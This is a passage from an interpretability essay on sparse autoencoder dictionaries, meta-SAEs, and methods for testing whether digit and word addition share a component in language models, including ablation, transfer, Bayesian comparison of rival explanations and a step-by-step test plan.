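The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size. A latent in a large autoencoder is therefore often close to a combination of latents in a smaller one.

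### Training latents that are harder to divide

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the same idea during training. The main autoencoder and the meta-SAE take turns to learn, and the main one pays a penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct:

p = exp(−|w − ŵ|² / σ²)

Here w is the latent's direction, ŵ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² (unrelated to the function σ above) sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.90, and one of 0.8 gives 0.45. The main autoencoder can reduce the penalty by moving its latents towards directions that the meta-SAE can't yet reconstruct.

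On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. It also made latents' activity easier to predict from written descriptions, raising the prediction score from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These gains are small. The description score rose for only 51.6% of matched latents. In one example, an ordinary autoencoder used a single latent for both meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", while the new method split them between two latents. The new latents are more specific but not easier to describe, with description scores of 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original.

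Strengthening the penalty made the results worse, and at the highest setting correlations between latents rose by about 3% to 4%. Levinson suggests that the penalty forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data. Levinson also notes that "Einstein" may be a good dictionary entry even though it can be divided.

### Geometry and use

A direction can be split into parts even if the network doesn't treat it as a combination. The meta-SAE measures only how latents' directions relate to one another, not how later layers respond to them.

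For example, suppose the "scientist" and "German" parts of the Einstein direction each add 1 to a neuron's input, and the neuron becomes active only above 1.5. It will respond to the two together but to neither alone, so the combination acts as a single unit for that neuron. Another neuron might respond to "scientist" whether or not "German" is present. The direction could therefore act as a single unit in some parts of the network and as a combination of separate parts in others.

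A part's share of a direction is also a poor guide to its importance. In the Jacobian lens experiment, swapping the readable part of an intermediate result changed the answer more often than swapping the much larger remainder.

The geometry can still matter because attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. Any component that reads the "scientist" direction will therefore pick up some signal from "Einstein", unless another part of the "Einstein" direction cancels it. An interchange intervention could test whether this signal affects the model's answers. A researcher could replace the "German" part of the Einstein latent with "French", then check whether the model changes its answer about Einstein's nationality but not about relativity.

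### How the dictionary changes the answer

The colours and shapes show what this means for skills. Let the skills be naming a blue square and naming a blue circle. With the six-latent dictionary, they are compositional:

- P(name a blue square) = {blue, square}
- P(name a blue circle) = {blue, circle}

With the nine-latent dictionary, each looks atomic:

- P(name a blue square) = {blue square}
- P(name a blue circle) = {blue circle}

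Ablating "blue" damages both skills, while ablating "blue square" damages only one. The two ablation matrices would support opposite hypotheses about the same network. The same problem can affect real circuits, since replacing neurons with latents made the circuit for addition much more consistent across examples.

Small dictionaries leave features out, so choosing the smallest one doesn't solve the problem. Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary of 768. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the purpose.

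Whether a skill counts as one feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary, but the network's response to a given change in its activations is independent of the dictionary. If the same change to the colour information turns "blue square" into "red square" and "blue circle" into "red circle", the two skills use the same representation of colour, even if the dictionary has no entry for "blue".

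## Weighing the evidence against rival explanations

Suppose that training a model on digit addition also improves its word addition, and that ablating the circuit for digit addition harms both. A shared {add} could explain both results, but so could a shared step that writes numbers, or a component that the model needs for almost everything. Before concluding that the two skills share {add}, a researcher has to work out which other explanations would have produced the same results.

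### What each rival predicts

The table compares a shared {add} with six rival explanations. The interchange column covers tests in which the researcher moves a value or an operation from a digit sum into a word sum.

| Explanation | Transfer to word addition | Ablating digit addition's circuit | Interchange | Result that best separates it from a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Yes, if the model still has to learn to add | Harms both kinds of addition, but not unrelated skills | The answer changes as predicted | |
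| General ability or general damage | Yes, and to most other skills | Harms most skills | No predictable change | An unrelated skill of similar difficulty changes too |
| Shared input format or answer step | Yes, and to other tasks with that format | Harms other tasks with that format | Moving a finished answer works, but moving an operation does not | An unrelated task with the same format changes too |
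| Similar training data | Yes | Harms only digit addition | No predictable change | The gain disappears when the training data contain no word sums |
| Features that share neurons but not a function | None, or a loss | Harms both if it removes whole neurons | No predictable change | Ablating one feature's direction harms only one skill |
| Separate copies of the part | Little or none | Harms only digit addition | Can work if both copies use the same code | Ablating each copy harms only its own skill |
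| A redundant direct route | Possible | Barely harms word addition | Weak or no change | Ablating {add} harms word addition only after the researcher blocks the direct route |

The first four rivals can make two skills appear to share a part when they don't. Separate copies and direct routes can instead hide something the skills have in common. With a direct route, for example, the network might use {add} for word addition but also have memorised many of the answers.

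Two tasks can appear to share part of a skill when they share only the step that produces the answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen identified attention heads using a task with symbols and found that the same heads affected decisions about English reports, but both tasks ended in "yes" or "no". In another test, they selected heads that carried the influence of the prompt's symbols on a choice between "various" and "successful", then ablated those heads with different answer words. This removed 77% of the symbols' influence on a choice between "yes" and "no", but only 38% on a choice between "cat" and "dog". What these heads do therefore depends partly on the answer words. Li, Khargonekar and Shen acknowledge that their results don't separate shared processing of evidence from a shared way of giving the answer.

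A researcher can separate the effect of similar training data from that of a shared procedure by varying the two independently. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) arranges problems in a two-by-two grid of topics and reasoning approaches, holds out one cell, and trains on each of the others in turn. Every cell also serves as training data, so an unusually helpful set of problems can't favour one side of the comparison. Training on problems with the same approach as the held-out cell helped more than training on problems on the same topic.

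Researchers can mistake a single part for separate copies, as well as the reverse. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five small models. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, but connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

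Repeated searches within one frequency band also produced different circuits, because several sets of connections could do the job and each search settled on one of them. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules that used separate components, and the method detected the difference. Because repeated searches can find different circuits, a small overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that the skills use different parts. A better test is whether each circuit works for the other skill.

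### Four combinations of transfer and cross-damage

If training on one skill improves another and ablating the first skill's circuit harms the second, separate copies are an unlikely explanation, but general machinery and a shared format remain possible. To exclude machinery that every task needs, a researcher can remove the components common to all the circuits before comparing them. If two tasks overlap unusually strongly only before this removal, their overlap probably consists of general machinery. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that removing the network common to every circuit did not change which tasks overlapped most. It also found that most connections shared by its circuits involved MLP blocks, even though the models had far more attention heads.

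When training on one skill improves another, but ablating the parts used for one doesn't damage the other, this often suggests that the transfer came from the training data. Examples of one skill may contain practice at the other, and the model may have learned a separate part for each. Training may also have drawn out an ability the model already had. But the skills could still share a part, because a direct route around that part or self-repair can prevent the damage that ablation would otherwise cause.

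Cross-damage without transfer is common in models that have already finished most of their training. If a model can already add, more practice with digits will do little to improve its word addition, even if the two skills share a part. Training on one skill can also overwrite something the other needs. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. Training on one kind of task did not improve another despite overlap between their components, and training on one task could harm another whose components overlapped heavily with its own. The training might have changed a part that both tasks use, or it might have disturbed separate features in the same components. Ablating individual directions could help distinguish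 these cases.

If digit addition and word addition show neither transfer nor cross-damage, they may use separate parts, which could be copies of the same part. Or the experiment may have been too insensitive to detect a shared part. A researcher can check this by running the same procedure on two skills that almost certainly share a part, such as digit addition with two slightly different wordings. If neither effect appears there either, the original result is only weak evidence that digit and word addition use separate parts.

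### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change a researcher's confidence in each explanation. The researcher starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the probability of the observed result under that explanation, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a shared part and three rival explanations are equally likely. Training on digit addition improves word addition, and ablating the circuit for digit addition harms word addition. Both tasks require answers in digits. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

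| Explanation | Initial probability | Probability of transfer | Probability of cross-damage, given transfer | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Shared answer step | 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 33% |
| General ability or damage | 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Separate copies | 25% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% |

After the transfer result, the probability of a shared part is 31%. The ablation result raises it only to 33%, because an answer step or general machinery would have produced both results just as often. If the researcher had left out those two plausible rivals and considered only a shared part and separate copies, the same evidence would have raised the probability of a shared part from 50% to 97%.

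Now suppose the researcher ablates the same circuit while the model answers questions such as "What is the atomic number of silver?" The answer, 47, is also written in digits, but the model has to recall it instead of adding.

| Explanation | Probability before the control | Probability that the control is unharmed | Probability if it is unharmed | Probability if it is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
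| Shared part | 33% | 0.8 | 78% | 10% |
| Shared answer step | 33% | 0.1 | 10% | 45% |
| General ability or damage | 33% | 0.1 | 10% | 45% |
| Separate copies | 1% | 0.9 | 2% | under 1% |

This control is far more informative than the ablation matrix. If atomic numbers survive the ablation, the odds of a shared part against a shared answer step rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The ablation matrix left those odds unchanged, since 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. These factors don't depend on the initial probabilities, so researchers who start with different views should still agree on which experiment is more useful.

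The control task has to be about as fragile as addition. If atomic numbers are so easy for the model that the control would survive damage to the answer step half the time, the factor falls from 8 to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the ablation does harm the control, the researcher needs another task, with answers in words, to distinguish damage to a shared answer step from general damage.

### The case of addition in digits and in words

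de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and each problem had two or three numbers to add or subtract.

To find a circuit, the researchers swapped the plus and minus signs in each problem, so that "44 + 22" became "44 − 22". They kept the 1% of MLP neurons that most affected the model's preference between its own answers to the two versions. Because they used the model's own answers, right or wrong, they could find circuits even in formats where the model usually failed. They then used the Jaccard index to measure how much each word circuit overlapped with the digit circuit.

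| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belonged to the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, but exceeding chance is a weak test. In the 46-task study by Han and colleagues, average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. They used a stricter cut-off, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the overlap between digit and English sums isn't obviously larger than that between two different tasks in one domain.

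The correlations between models could also arise because more capable models are better at word sums and, for unrelated reasons, have more overlap. Thirteen models are too few to rule this out. The order of the three languages may reflect how often each one appeared in the models' training data.

Comparisons within a single model avoid some of these problems. De Varda and colleagues measured each word problem's "loading", meaning how much of the model's preference depended on the digit circuit. Correct answers had significantly higher loadings than wrong ones in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Accuracy was close to zero at low loadings, while at high loadings a correct answer was more likely but far from certain. We would expect this if word addition needs both {read number words} and {add}, since a model can use the right part for adding and still misread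 the numbers.

Easy problems might have both high loadings and correct answers without the loadings causing the correct answers. As a partial check, the researchers compared loading in Llama-3.1-8B with the model's uncertainty about its next token and with three other predictors of accuracy. Loading still helped predict which answers were correct. In English, it accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness, about as much as uncertainty (11.9%). In Spanish and Italian, uncertainty accounted for more than loading did.

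They also tested the digit circuit by intervention. While a model read a word problem with its signs swapped, they set the circuit's neurons to their values on the original problem and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, it moved further on problems that the model solved. This relationship was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers. But both versions of each problem were in the same format, so the intervention did not transfer any values from digits to words.

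A shared answer step could still explain much of this, but one result counts against it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers built one digit circuit from 1,600 problems that the model solved and another from 400 that it got wrong. Loading on the first circuit correlated with accuracy in English words at 0.38, and loading on the second at −0.05. A step that only writes numbers should be active for wrong answers too, so loading on either circuit should have correlated with accuracy. However, the second circuit came from a quarter as many problems and may simply be noisier.

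### Separating the calculation from the wording

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used more direct controls for format in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* Four of their tasks vary the question format, the answer format and the need to calculate.

| Task | Question | Answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Sum in words | two times one plus three | five | Yes |
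| Spell out | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three | No |
| Convert to digits | two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 | No |

The two calculation tasks had relatively similar circuits, although they share neither a question format nor an answer format. The two conversion tasks also had relatively similar circuits. If format determined the circuit, the circuit for sums in digits should look more like the circuits for the conversion tasks than like the circuit for the other calculation task. The circuits for calculating and spelling out were not markedly similar, even though the model read the same expression in both tasks.

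Kisako and colleagues defined circuits by the connections between components and tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They kept the circuit's connections intact and gave all other connections the values from an altered question. The circuits for digit sums and word sums had similar patterns of success across the ten tasks.

This test gave a misleading result when every circuit had to contain the same number of connections. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out could also do sums reasonably well. The researchers suggest that an easy task needs fewer connections, so fixing the size adds connections that the task doesn't need. Using the smallest circuit for each task that preserved 85% of performance on that task reduced the problem.

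These controls make it unlikely that a shared format explains all of the overlap. They don't rule out a shared step that produces a calculated number, because the conversion tasks have no such number. The experiment also scored only the first token of each answer, so the model could get credit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" by converting just the 2.

The same doubt applies to the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found to be shared across symbols, word problems and code. For addition in Llama-3-8B, about 79% of the patterns that these neurons responded to concerned the result, and the rest concerned the numbers being added. Many of the shared neurons may therefore represent a sum that the model has already calculated. They could also be part of the calculation, since a neuron that favours all answers ending in 5 helps to narrow down the result.

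The evidence makes it likely that digit and word sums share late machinery for producing a numerical result, but it is less clear that this machinery does the adding. De Varda and colleagues note that they can measure whether two formats use the same neurons, but not what those neurons compute.

Neither de Varda and colleagues nor Kisako and colleagues trained models on one format and tested them on the other, so there is also no transfer result. Models have little room to improve at ordinary addition in digits, so a researcher could teach a model a new operation, such as adding two numbers and then adding 3, using only digits. If the model could then do it in words, the two formats would probably use the same part of the model to carry out the operation. The model would also need to practise some familiar operations in words with the same answer format, so that failure could not come from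 the format alone.

### A test plan

The steps below are in order because each one limits how freely a researcher can interpret the results of the next.

1. **State the part and its predictions.** Write down P(s) for each skill and say which result would count against sharing. "Digit addition and word addition both use {add}" may still be too vague. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Two formats could share the neurons for units and have separate ones for hundreds, so the claim should specify which part of addition they share.

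2. **Choose near and far control skills.** A near control differs from the skill in one respect. Digit comparison has the same input but no adding, and recalling an atomic number has the same kind of answer. A far control, such as making a verb agree with its subject, detects general damage. All of them should be about as difficult as the skill itself. For transfer, the researcher also needs a copy of the model trained only on the format. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) recommends crediting a gain to a shared procedure only if it survives format controls and a scoring method that treats equivalent answers alike.

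3. **Fix the units and thresholds.** Decide whether to compare heads, neurons or directions, and how many to keep, before seeing any overlap. An overlap of 1 is not a realistic standard for a shared part. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66. A researcher can find a suitable upper reference point by splitting the examples of digit addition in half and extracting a circuit from each. Far controls provide a lower one.

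4. **Hold out data.** Find the circuit on one set of problems and measure its effects on another. If 17 + 25 is in the second set, leave it out of the first in every format, because the model or the circuit could otherwise be fitted to that answer. When correcting for the number of candidate transfers, Shan also counted those that the model performed too poorly to test, so leaving them out could not make the surviving result look stronger.

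5. **Vary the seeds and models.** Repeat the training as well as the tests, and extract each circuit several times. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most extractions. Include models from different families, since several sizes of one model may share a quirk of its training data.

6. **Intervene on the part.** First ablate the proposed part alone, and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size in the same layers. Then move the operation between formats, as Shan did between integers and letters. Suppose the model reads "thirty plus four", which should give 34. The researcher takes the difference between the activations for "17 − 5" and "17 + 5" and adds it to the model's activations. If the two formats share a representation of the operation, the answer should move towards 26, which is thirty minus four. An answer of 12 would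 mean that the researcher had moved the finished result of 17 − 5 instead.
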